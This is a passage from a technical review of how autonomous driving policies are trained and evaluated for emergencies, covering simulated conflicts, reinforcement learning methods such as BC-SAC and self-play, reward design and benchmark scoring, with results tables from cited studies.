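In some generated conflicts, a collision is unavoidable. Suppose a car cuts in while traveling 22 miles per hour slower than the car behind it. Braking at 0.7 g, the car behind needs a gap of about 7 meters to match its speed. If the gap is 10 meters, it has about 0.3 seconds to start braking. If the gap is 6 meters, even instant braking at that rate doesn't prevent the collision. Such a scene would contain no successful braking for a policy to learn from.

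Pal and colleagues reduce the problem by aiming the other car at where the policy's car will soon be, instead of where it is now. They found that aiming at its current position often caused abrupt collisions that left little opportunity to react.

They also measured how far the steered car's speed, acceleration and abruptness deviated from ordinary driving. The deviation was 0.36 to 0.38, comparable to SafeSim's. This suggests that the cars moved in physically plausible ways, but it doesn't show whether, or how often, real drivers cut in under those circumstances. Some real near-crashes also begin with extraordinary driving, such as braking at full force or crossing a lane without looking. A generator that stays close to ordinary driving will tend to leave those out.

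Simulation also covers some emergencies better than others. In Pal and colleagues' simulation, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, so a child who stayed on the sidewalk in the recording never steps into the road. Cut-ins and braking by the car ahead are still a sensible place to start, because rear-end conflicts made up most of the near-crashes in SHRP 2 in which adult drivers were at fault.

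It is also unclear how many conflicts to add. Too many would make the policy expect cut-ins in ordinary traffic, as repeating emergency scenes would. ChauffeurNet's weight of one-tenth is meant to address the same problem, but Bansal and colleagues chose it for half-meter offsets.

### New views for the cameras

Many policies take camera images as input, so changing the car's path or adding a hazard also requires new images. Recent methods replace the flat-ground assumption with *neural reconstruction*, in which a network learns the structure of a recorded scene and then renders it from positions the cameras never occupied. If the reconstruction is good, a child in the scene should appear upright from any angle. But the recording contains only the surfaces that the cameras saw. Moving the car 2 meters to the left might expose the area behind a parked van, for which the software has no recorded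 data.

*SimScale* (2025) applies this approach on a large scale. It perturbs the car's path and renders what every camera would have seen along the new path. The policy then trains on the real and simulated examples together, according to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *SimScale* discusses limitations of both the scene simulation and the "pseudo-expert", a stand-in for the human driver, who was never in the altered scene.

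Models trained on driving video can generate scenes that nobody recorded. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys dozens of them. GAIA-2, for example, lets people control the road users in a generated video. SynDiff-AD creates images from text descriptions to fill gaps in a dataset, and LiDAR-EDIT changes the layout of objects in recorded laser scans. In principle, such tools could create emergencies that are missing from the logs, such as a child on the road.

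Zeng and Dong call consistency over time a primary challenge, because many of these models generate each frame from the previous ones and errors accumulate. A five-second emergency at ten frames per second is 50 frames, and a pedestrian who changes size or vanishes halfway through would teach the policy the wrong thing. They also note that better-looking video doesn't necessarily lead to safer driving.

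Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticize ChauffeurNet's perturbations as heuristic and hard to implement. They instead use a *world model*, a network that predicts the next situation from the current one and the car's action. It represents each situation as a list of 512 numbers instead of an image. During training, the policy acts inside the world model and reaches states that no human drove through. A penalty grows with the distance between the predicted states and those in the human recording, so the policy learns actions that lead back toward the recorded drive.

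In one CARLA town, the resulting policy completed 80% of its routes without a crash, compared with 30% for plain cloning with the same network design. The overall driving scores were closer, at 80 and 70. Popov and colleagues also took over the steering for 0.3 seconds at a time and turned it 30 degrees to one side. In the example they show, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while theirs finished the route. In their experience, ten times as much data didn't fix the cloned policy's drift.

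These are recoveries again, because the penalty favors returning to what the human did. Each training example also lasts only 1.2 seconds, too short for a full stop from 25 miles per hour at 0.7 g. Popov and colleagues can turn the numbers back into pictures for inspection. In one published example, the scene is mostly faithful, but some vehicles contain visible errors, which would matter a great deal in a collision.

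### Who supplies the correct action?

Even a perfectly realistic emergency needs a label, a path for the policy to copy. For a recovery, the recorded path is a good label. For a manufactured conflict, the label usually comes from a program that plans a path with full knowledge of the simulated scene. Popov and colleagues say such planners typically rely on suboptimal heuristics.

The policy then learns the program's habits. If the program never swerves, like the CARLA expert that Codevilla and colleagues used, even a million generated emergencies will contain no swerves. A more capable program, like the expert that Nguyen and colleagues revised, may react to hazards that the policy can't see. So generating more scenes varies the hazards, but the responses are still limited to what the program can do.

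Recognizing a bad path is easier than producing a good one, and some recent work uses this. Many current policies generate several candidate paths, and a separate network, the *scorer*, picks one. Li and colleagues observe that a competent planner's candidates are mostly similar and collision-free, so the scorer gets few training examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They left the planner unchanged and made such examples for the scorer from the human driver's recorded path.

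One set of altered paths bends sideways toward the edge of the road. The other follows the human's path but goes farther along it, toward the vehicle ahead. For each scene, the software searches for one path that would end 0.5 meters short of that vehicle and three that would overlap it by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 meters. Because a car doesn't follow a planned path exactly, the software runs each path through the benchmark's simulator, then labels it using the benchmark's rules. All the paths start from the car's real position, so they need no new images.

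The paths that run into the vehicle ahead are roughly what a policy would produce if it failed to brake enough, so they are well suited to teaching the importance of braking. The measured benefit was small, however. On NAVSIM, where a single at-fault collision reduces a scene's score to zero, the manufactured examples raised the overall score by 0.4 points with one planner and 0.3 with another, to 90.1 and 90.4 out of 100. In an older version of the benchmark, the collision component rose from 98.4 to 98.6 and from 98.2 to 98.3. Collisions were already so rare that there was little room for a larger gain.

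Each test scene covers only four seconds, and the other road users don't react to the car. The scorer, like PLUTO's check on its candidate paths, can select a swerve only if the planner has proposed one.

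## What does learning by trial and reward in simulation add?

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely, so no one has to supply the correct action for an artificial emergency.

### Why a reward can teach what no demonstration shows

Suppose a child steps out 15 meters ahead of a simulated car going 25 miles per hour. If the policy keeps going at that speed, the car hits her about 13 decisions later and the policy loses one point. Because the policy's actions are partly random, it brakes in time in a few attempts and loses nothing. Training uses that difference in score to make braking more likely, even though no human driver ever faced this situation.

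The penalty arrives more than a second after the decision that could have prevented it. Training allows for this by judging each action on all the rewards that follow, with later ones counting slightly less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, a one-point penalty still counts as 0.88 points against the action taken 13 steps earlier, when the child appears. The policy gains nothing by waiting a second to brake, as a human would, or by copying the car's recent motion, since there is no human driver to start braking.

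A reward can also reflect how harmful a mistake is, which the cloning loss ignores. In the earlier example of 100 pedestrians near a curb, 95 drivers carried on and 5 braked, so a policy that always picks the most common action never brakes. Suppose carrying on would have hit the five pedestrians the drivers braked for. If the reward subtracts 1 point for a collision and 0.02 for slowing down, carrying on loses 0.05 points per scene on average, so the policy learns to slow down in all 100 scenes.

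Trial and reward in simulation also helps when the human driver saw something the policy can't, because the policy can still learn from simulated outcomes which views call for caution. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested this on recordings from Waymo's public dataset by limiting what the policy could observe. Adding a reward term with one-twentieth the weight of the cloning term improved the safety measures.

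Learning by trial and reward still requires the hazard to occur in the simulator. The policy also has to try a good response at least occasionally, because it can't learn that swerving works if it never swerves.

### Adding a reward to cloning

A reward for avoiding collisions contains nothing about how people normally drive, so researchers often keep the recordings as well. At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two in a method called BC-SAC, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The policy π maximizes

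E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

The first term is the expected total reward when the policy drives in the simulator. R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t, and γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The second term is ordinary cloning with log loss, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs D, and λ sets its weight. In situations that drivers often met, both terms shape the policy. Where there are no recordings, the cloning term gives no direct guidance, and the policy must learn from the reward. Waymo's web summary of the project, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, describes this as falling back on reward signals.

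Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy drives ten-second scenes in the simulator, which stores each state, action and reward.
2. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state.
3. The policy shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly and toward the recorded human actions, with a small bonus for keeping some randomness.

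The reward is the sum of two parts:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here d is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The penalty per step is 0 when the car passes another vehicle with a meter to spare, 0.8 points at 20 centimeters, and 1 point on contact. Unlike ChauffeurNet's collision loss, this penalty starts before the outlines overlap, but both ignore the speed of impact. The reward has no term for progress, comfort or traffic law, because Lu and colleagues relied on imitation for those.

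Other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. The researchers kept the scenes to ten seconds partly so that the policy's car would not stray too far from the recording.

To find difficult scenes, they trained Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty classifier on 5,600 scenes that people had labeled as collisions or near misses and 80,000 scenes without that label. The classifier then ranked 4 million scenes. The hardest 1% made a training set of 40,000 scenes, and the hardest 10% made one of 400,000. The unselected training set had 6.4 million.

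### What the combination achieved

The researchers compared BC-SAC with plain cloning, with SAC (the same reinforcement learning method without imitation), and with MGAIL, the closed-loop imitation method that Bronstein and colleagues also used. A policy fails a scene if it hits something or leaves the road at any moment. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. Route progress is the distance covered on the unselected test scenes, as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

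| Method | Trained on | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | All | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| MGAIL | All | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| SAC | All | 5.29 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.66 | 77.8 |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| Cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
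| SAC | Hardest 10% | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |
| Cloning | Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.63 | 6.85 | 94.1 |
| MGAIL | Hardest 1% | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 3.79 | 93.1 |
| SAC | Hardest 1% | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.46 | 5.98 | 75.6 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 1% | 3.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.38 | 75.0 |

After training on the hardest 10% of scenes, BC-SAC failed in about 31 of the 1,200 hardest test scenes (2.59%), while plain cloning failed in about 69. BC-SAC therefore had 55% fewer failures than plain cloning, and it had 40% fewer than training on reward alone. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of more than 38%, is relative to MGAIL, which failed in 4.21% of the scenes.

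BC-SAC achieved this partly by driving less far, covering 87.6% of the human's distance against 96.6% for MGAIL. A reward without a progress term doesn't discourage shorter trips. In a separate test, a small reward for progress made the car go considerably farther without much loss of safety, but a large one made the results worse.

On unselected scenes, MGAIL failed less often than BC-SAC (2.45% against 2.81%). Unexpectedly, BC-SAC also failed more often on these scenes than on the hardest 1% of scenes. The unselected test scenes come from different recordings than the ranked ones, which may partly explain this.

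The researchers also sorted a sample of failures by type, 40 for each method.

| Type of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something while passing | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Moved into another lane and collided | 0 | 7 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 2 | 1 |
| Hit by a replayed road user | 6 | 15 |

The reward mostly reduced clipping and leaving the road, the two errors it penalizes most directly. BC-SAC had fewer failures overall, but about the same share of each method's failures came from driving into another vehicle, the type closest to a failure to brake.

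### Why cloning got worse on the hardest scenes alone

Training the cloned policy only on the hardest 1% of scenes raised its failure rate on unselected scenes from 4.35% to 6.85%. On the hardest scenes, its failure rate was 7.66%, compared with 9.74% after training on all scenes and 5.79% after training on the hardest 10%.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to imitation needing a lot of data, because a policy has to infer what drivers want and avoid from examples alone. The hardest 1% is about 111 hours of driving, compared with about 1,100 for the hardest 10%. The smaller set probably also has too few examples of ordinary steering corrections, and a policy that drifts can fail in any scene. A developer therefore can't fix a cloned policy by retraining it on a small collection of emergencies.

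BC-SAC's failure rates rose much less under the same restriction, to 3.61% on the hardest scenes. The simulator gives feedback in every state the policy reaches, recorded or not, so the policy depends less on the number of recordings. But its route progress fell to 75% and varied widely between training runs, which suggests that it had also become worse at normal driving.

### Training a cloned policy further

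Developers now often clone a policy first and then train it with rewards, a sequence known as *post-training*. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of such methods. In its general formula, the policy maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy. In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning better suited to refining a driving policy than to teaching it from scratch.

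A popular technique, group-relative optimization, doesn't need a critic. The policy proposes several paths for the same scene, and each path is rewarded or penalized by how far its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose a policy proposes eight paths when a child steps into the road. Seven hit her and score 0, and one brakes and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the braking path gets +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. If all eight paths hit her, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from them.

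Cloned policies often produce nearly identical candidate paths. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight paths from their policy for the same scene. The paths lay only 2 centimeters apart on average, so the group contained no swerve. Yang and colleagues describe ways to add variety, such as DIAL, which gives the policy a different intended maneuver for each candidate path.

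Reinforcement learning is harder in practice for camera-based policies, because the simulator has to render images at every step. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher whose inputs are a map and the positions of other road users, which require no rendering. The cloned camera policy then drives through neural reconstructions of real recordings while the teacher supplies the correct actions. This raised the driving scores of two policies by factors of 1.6 and 9.5, though the larger factor implies that that policy started with a very low score.

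NVIDIA recommends this kind of training. Its developer guide describes AlpaGym, a program that connects a policy to the company's AlpaSim simulator so that the policy can learn from the consequences of its own actions. Users write their own reward from measurements that the simulator provides. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds a step in which a large driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, searches the recordings for interesting scenes and labels them with plausible paths. Both documents describe tools for other developers, so they don't show how any particular car learned to drive. In a survey from late 2025, Karkus and colleagues still found gaps between research on closed-loop training and industry practice.

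### Putting hazards into the simulator

Simulated scenes built from ordinary driving logs contain emergencies as rarely as the logs do. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that alters scenes to target the current policy's weaknesses. The method compares the threat to the policy's car in the original and altered scenes and uses the difference to guide further changes. The policy learned more from these targeted changes than from random ones. It reached strong safety results after about 4 million simulated kilometers, a distance over which ordinary driving would include about 540 near-crashes at the SHRP 2 rate.

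A policy can meet a hazard many times without learning to respond to it reliably. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a test in CARLA in which a large truck parked at the roadside hides a hazard. Failures continued even after extended training, and temporary gains in reward came with repeated safety violations. The paper's own method, which adds guidance from an expert policy trained on human demonstrations and takeovers, was more successful.

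### Learning from unsafe alternatives

Because the policy's own samples were so similar, Zhang and colleagues collected failures without any trial driving. For each recorded scene, they searched a fixed list of 16,000 four-second paths and kept those that averaged 0.3 to 1 meter from the human's path and scored zero under the NAVSIM benchmark's rules, for example because they led to a collision. About 86% of the training examples had at least one such path.

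Their method, NegWAM, keeps the original imitation loss and adds two others. The first pushes the policy's predicted path away from each unsafe one:

loss = max(0.9a − d, 0)

Here a is the distance between the unsafe path and the human's, and d is the distance between the unsafe path and the policy's. If the unsafe path is 0.8 meters from the human's, the loss penalizes the policy whenever its path comes within 0.72 meters of the unsafe one. The penalty is zero at the human's path, so the loss doesn't work against imitation there. The second loss trains the network to rate the human's path as a better fit for the scene than the unsafe paths.

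NegWAM, which builds on DriveWAM, raised the score on NAVSIM's difficult test scenes from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100. Further training without NegWAM's new losses gave 38.2, so those losses account for most of the gain. But the at-fault collision part of the score didn't improve. In the recorded scenes, it was 96.6 for NegWAM and 96.8 for DriveWAM. The large gain was in staying on the drivable area, where the score rose from 88.7 to 94.4.

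The researchers also tested the policy in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images. The overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6 because the score on easy scenes rose from 64.0 to 81.7. On Extreme, the most difficult level, the score fell from 12.6 to 10.8. NegWAM also takes 0.88 seconds to compute a plan on the researchers' hardware, the same as DriveWAM. At 25 miles per hour, the car travels almost 10 meters in that time, which would use up the margin in most emergencies.

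### Learning from copies of itself

In *self-play*, the policy controls many cars in the same simulated scene, so it learns by driving among copies of itself. Early in training, the copies drive almost randomly and create conflicts that careful human drivers rarely would. The surrounding cars drive better as the policy improves.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving this approach needs. They first clone a small policy from a small amount of human driving data, then train a new policy through self-play. The new policy receives +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It also receives a penalty that grows as its action probabilities move away from the cloned policy's in the situations the new policy reaches.

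Training used 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. They also tested SMART, an imitation method they refined in closed-loop simulation.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions (% of scenes) | All collisions (% of scenes) |
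|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Self-play with cloned policy | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Self-play with cloned policy | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Self-play with cloned policy | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Thirty minutes of ordinary driving at 25 miles per hour has about a 0.3% chance of including a near-crash, so the ability to avoid collisions must have come almost entirely from simulation. The human data shaped the style of driving, and collisions were also milder with it. The share of at-fault collisions that involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% under self-play alone to 2.0% with human data.

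In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable because a replayed car cut in too abruptly. Cornelisse's team also gave its policies exact positions rather than camera images.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to camera policies. Its simulator draws cars and pedestrians as plain boxes, which is fast enough for about 50,000 steps per second. A teacher policy first learns by self-play from exact positions. It then corrects a camera policy while the camera policy controls every car in the scene, a version of DAgger. The researchers then retrain only the part of the network that interprets images, to handle real ones.

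In HUGSIM, the resulting policy scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for the same network trained on human paths, but only 21.6 against 32.5 on the Extreme level. Like NegWAM, it improved the average but did worse on the level where evasive maneuvers are probably most needed. BC-SAC, in contrast, gained the most in the hardest scenes, but those scenes contained only replayed traffic.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, also describes a teacher that learns without copying anyone. It trains in up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once, set up from real recordings. The reward at each step is

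r = h + (1 − d) · (g + (1/110) · q₁ · q₂ · … · q₆)

Here h is the penalty for a serious event such as a collision, d is 1 if that event ended the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six q values, each between 0 and 1, measure safety, comfort and rule-following. Because the formula multiplies them, a safe but very uncomfortable step earns almost no reward.

A camera policy then learned from the teacher's driving and scored 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. These scores reflect only what the benchmark's rules measure over a few seconds. In the main training setup, most of the surrounding cars followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, and a few could brake sharply in front of the teacher's car. Pedestrians repeated their recorded movements, so the teacher could practice rear-end emergencies far more than reacting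 to a child who steps into the road. For real-world deployment, Xiaomi's team uses a self-play version, because replayed and rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do.

### Choosing the reward

Training with a reward removes the need to find examples of evasive maneuvers, but someone has to choose the reward's values, which is also difficult. In the example of 100 pedestrians, the penalty for slowing down was 0.02 points, and the policy learned to slow down every time. If the penalty had been 0.06, more than the average penalty for carrying on, the policy would have learned never to slow down. Actual collisions are much rarer than 5 in 100, so it is harder to judge the right ratio between the penalties for slowing down and for a collision.

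Yang and colleagues report that researchers usually tune the weights of reward terms by hand, and that a policy can raise its total score by exploiting an easy term without driving better. Many methods use a benchmark's score as the reward, so a high score on that benchmark is weaker evidence of good driving. Cornelisse and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural and cautious driving.

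Imitation reduces the number of terms in the reward, but it can also hold back an unusual response. Suppose the cloned policy's training data had no examples of a child stepping out, and the policy gives "carry on" a probability of 99%. If the new policy reduces that probability to 1%, the penalty for departing from the cloned policy is about 4.5 times its weight. At 50%, it is only about 0.6 times its weight. The penalty therefore pushes the new policy toward hesitation when the cloned policy is wrong. The penalty evidently didn't prevent learning in Cornelisse's experiments, where the final policies did much better than the cloned ones, but the result depends on the weight.

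### Unnatural driving

Policies trained without any imitation tend to drive in ways that other road users wouldn't expect. Lu's team found that SAC swerved more and accelerated more abruptly than human drivers. In Cornelisse's tests, cars trained by self-play alone drove very fast through narrow gaps and finished their trips in 38 steps on average. Cars trained with human data as well averaged 64 steps, kept longer following distances and yielded more at intersections. They scored 0.725 on a measure of resemblance to human traffic, compared with 0.680 for self-play alone and 0.755 for SMART.

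Such fast driving also causes emergencies, so a policy may learn to brake very well in simulation partly because its own driving so often requires hard braking.

### Traffic that doesn't react

Training against replayed traffic can discourage a policy from braking when it should. Suppose the policy's car is going 25 miles per hour with another car 15 meters behind it. A child steps out, and the policy brakes at 0.7 g and stops. If the driver behind kept a constant speed in the recording, the replayed car continues at 25 miles per hour and hits the policy's car about 2.2 seconds after the braking began. A real driver would probably have braked too. The policy receives a collision penalty for the correct response and may learn to brake less.

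This may partly explain why 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the policy's car. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how others would react to unusual actions, and suggest simulating traffic that reacts as a next step.

Reactive traffic changes what policies learn. When Cornelisse's team trained policies only against replayed traffic, the policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. Self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself, doesn't expose it to distracted drivers. Rowe and colleagues randomly vary the reward weights between cars to produce both cautious and aggressive drivers, which makes the traffic more varied but doesn't reproduce human inattention.

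### From the simulator to the road

BC-SAC and DriveZero both simulate the car's movement with a kinematic bicycle model, which calculates its next position from speed and steering angle and doesn't represent loss of tire grip. That matters little in ordinary driving, but a policy can learn to avoid a collision with a swerve that a real car couldn't make on a wet road, unless engineers also limit the forces it may use. Hard braking is easier to simulate because a single limit on deceleration captures most of it.

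Sensors create a second gap between simulation and real driving. A teacher that receives exact positions can be as hard to learn from as the CARLA experts that had information their students lacked. Boxes and reconstructed scenes also look different from a real street.

Few studies measure how much these gaps hurt performance. Yang and colleagues found only a handful of post-trained policies with results from real vehicles, and those are hard to compare because the cars, sensors, scenes and measures all differ. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results transfer to the road.

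## How can one tell whether a policy would make the maneuver?

Engineers usually test a cloned policy open-loop, by measuring the average distance between its predicted paths and the recorded human ones. This test is easy to run and needs no simulator, but engineers can learn very little from it about how the policy would act in an emergency.

### Why average error hides the problem

Bansal and colleagues compared two versions of ChauffeurNet on 10,000 recorded examples. The plain clone, M0, predicted positions closer to the human driver's than the final version, M4, but M4 drove far better in simulation.

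The test probably contained almost no emergencies. Near-crashes take up about one second in 130,000 of ordinary driving, so the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen moments include even one from a near-crash is about 7%. Even if ten of the 10,000 came from emergencies and the policy was wrong by 3 meters in each, the average error would rise by only 3 millimeters. M4's training also made it slightly less accurate at imitation, and that small loss adds to the average in every ordinary example.

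An open-loop test can detect that a policy hasn't learned to recover if the test includes situations that require recovery. On perturbed examples, where the car starts off course, M0 had larger errors than M1, which was trained on such examples. The test works less well for evasion, because a driver can often avoid a collision in several ways and the test compares the policy with only one of them.

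Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) found in *CriticalScenes* that path error and safety can move in opposite directions. Their software inserts a vehicle on a collision course into a reconstructed real scene and computes a path that avoids it. They further trained two existing planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 such scenes. The table compares the planners' path error in 20 other artificial emergencies with their collision rate in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop test.

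| Planner | Path error after 3 seconds (m) | Closed-loop collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 16.77 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, after | 1.99 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, before | 1.97 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, after | 2.39 | 28.2 |

UniAD matched the avoiding paths much more closely than before but crashed almost as often. SparseDrive matched them slightly less closely, but its collision rate nearly halved.

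### Rating several paths at the critical moment

Waymo's dataset of rare and difficult scenes comes with an open-loop measure that accepts more than one response. Xu and colleagues call it the Rater Feedback Score. They prepare each scene in three steps:

1. People watch a 20-second segment and pick the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible. Their instructions tell them to choose a frame in which the car has already started to respond.
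2. An existing prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths, and software reduces them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12.
3. Raters choose three 5-second paths, at least one of them a good response, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and subtract 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can subtract more when a path has several faults.

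The software then compares the policy's path with each rated path at 3 and 5 seconds:

score = s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), with m = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Here s is the raters' score, Δ_long and Δ_lat are the distances between the two paths along and across the direction of travel, and τ_long and τ_lat are the tolerances. At 25 miles per hour, the tolerances are 4 meters along and 1 meter across at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 meters at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values near walking pace. A policy within the tolerances gets the full score s. If a policy driving at 25 miles per hour is 1.5 meters to the side of the rated path at 3 seconds, m is 1.5 and a score of 10 falls to 3.2.

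At each of the two times, the software keeps the best of the three results. It averages the two it kept and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Waymo's baseline, a simplified driving model built on Gemini, scored 7.14 on an internal test set. Training on the difficult scenes, adding more cameras and sampling several answers raised this to 7.39. On the public leaderboard, the six methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best, Poutine, used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward in reinforcement learning.

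Across 19 submissions, average path error and the Rater Feedback Score were only mildly related. WayNet had one of the lowest path errors but a lower rater score than most.

The score is a better guide than average error, but it has gaps that matter for evasive maneuvers. Suppose the best-rated path stops 2 meters short of a child. A path that is 3.5 meters further along at 3 seconds has hit her, but it is within the 4-meter tolerance and can still score 10. A sensible swerve that no rater selected can score 4, the same as driving into the child. An average of 8 could come from scoring 8 in every scene, or 10 in two-thirds of them and 4 in the rest.

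The choice of critical moment also makes the test easier for a policy that copies the car's recent motion, because the past speed and acceleration it receives may already show the start of the response. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an open-loop test is a limitation, and say they chose it because simulating the cameras realistically would have cost too much.

### How a correct swerve can lose points

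Besides safety, many benchmarks measure comfort, progress and staying on the road. These are reasonable goals in ordinary driving, but an emergency can require a driver to give them up. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid a collision, and that comfort should come second when a scooter falls in front of the car.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, present a benchmark of 20,000 difficult driving clips with this score:

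score = C · D · (0.5 · H + 0.3 · P + 0.2 · M)

C measures whether the policy avoids at-fault collisions, D whether it stays on the drivable area, H how closely it follows the recorded human path, P its progress along the route, and M comfort. Suppose the recorded driver braked for a child, and a policy swerves around her with two wheels on the sidewalk. If that makes D zero, the whole score is zero, the same as if the policy had hit her. If the swerve stays on the road but H and M are zero, the policy can score at most 0.3.

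Even recorded human driving loses points under such rules. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga et al., 2026) reports that replaying the human drivers' paths in a set of hard scenes from nuPlan scores 85 out of 100, and it calls the scoring conservative.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful penalty for collisions in which the car didn't slow down during the preceding 20 frames. But it also multiplies the average safety score by an average comfort score, the share of short segments in which acceleration, turning and their rates of change all stay within limits. This lowers one policy's score from 36.88 to 11.85. A hard stop that saves a pedestrian could lower the comfort score. Similarly, *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists harsh swerving as a failure, along with collisions and not returning to normal driving.

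Developers can avoid the problem by reporting collisions, impact speed and comfort separately, and by judging comfort only in hazard-free scenes. They need hazard-free scenes anyway, because a policy that brakes hard for no reason would do well in a test with only emergencies.

### Closed-loop tests with staged collisions

NeuroNCAP stages emergencies in neural reconstructions of real street scenes. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes its 20 scenes, in which another vehicle approaches from the front or side or stops in the car's path. The paper fixed the navigation command to "straight" in these scenes so the command wouldn't force the car back to its route while it was avoiding a collision.

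*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of 28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for another planner, DiffusionDrive. Theocharous and colleagues report a rate nearly twice as high for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, 52.7%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or processed its output differently, so the rates are comparable only within each study.

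Seyam and colleagues then found that in about 96% of both planners' collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle, so the failure was in its response. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner detected it in at least half of the observations between 5 and 35 meters away, which doesn't guarantee detection in time to brake. With stricter or looser thresholds, the share ranged from 89% to 98%.

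DiffusionDrive crashed in about 7% of runs with a stationary vehicle, 50% with a vehicle approaching from the side, and 57% with an oncoming one. The stationary case resembles ordinary traffic, and the driving logs contain plenty of examples of stopping.

The researchers also trained both planners further on different kinds of artificial scenes, 50 of each kind, mixed with ordinary driving. The table shows the resulting collision rates, averaged over three training runs.

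| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive (%) | DiffusionDrive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recoveries from the car's own deviations | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles, with an avoiding path | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Vehicles passing close, with the recorded human path | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Conflicts designed against that planner, with an avoiding path | 12.2 | 19.2 |

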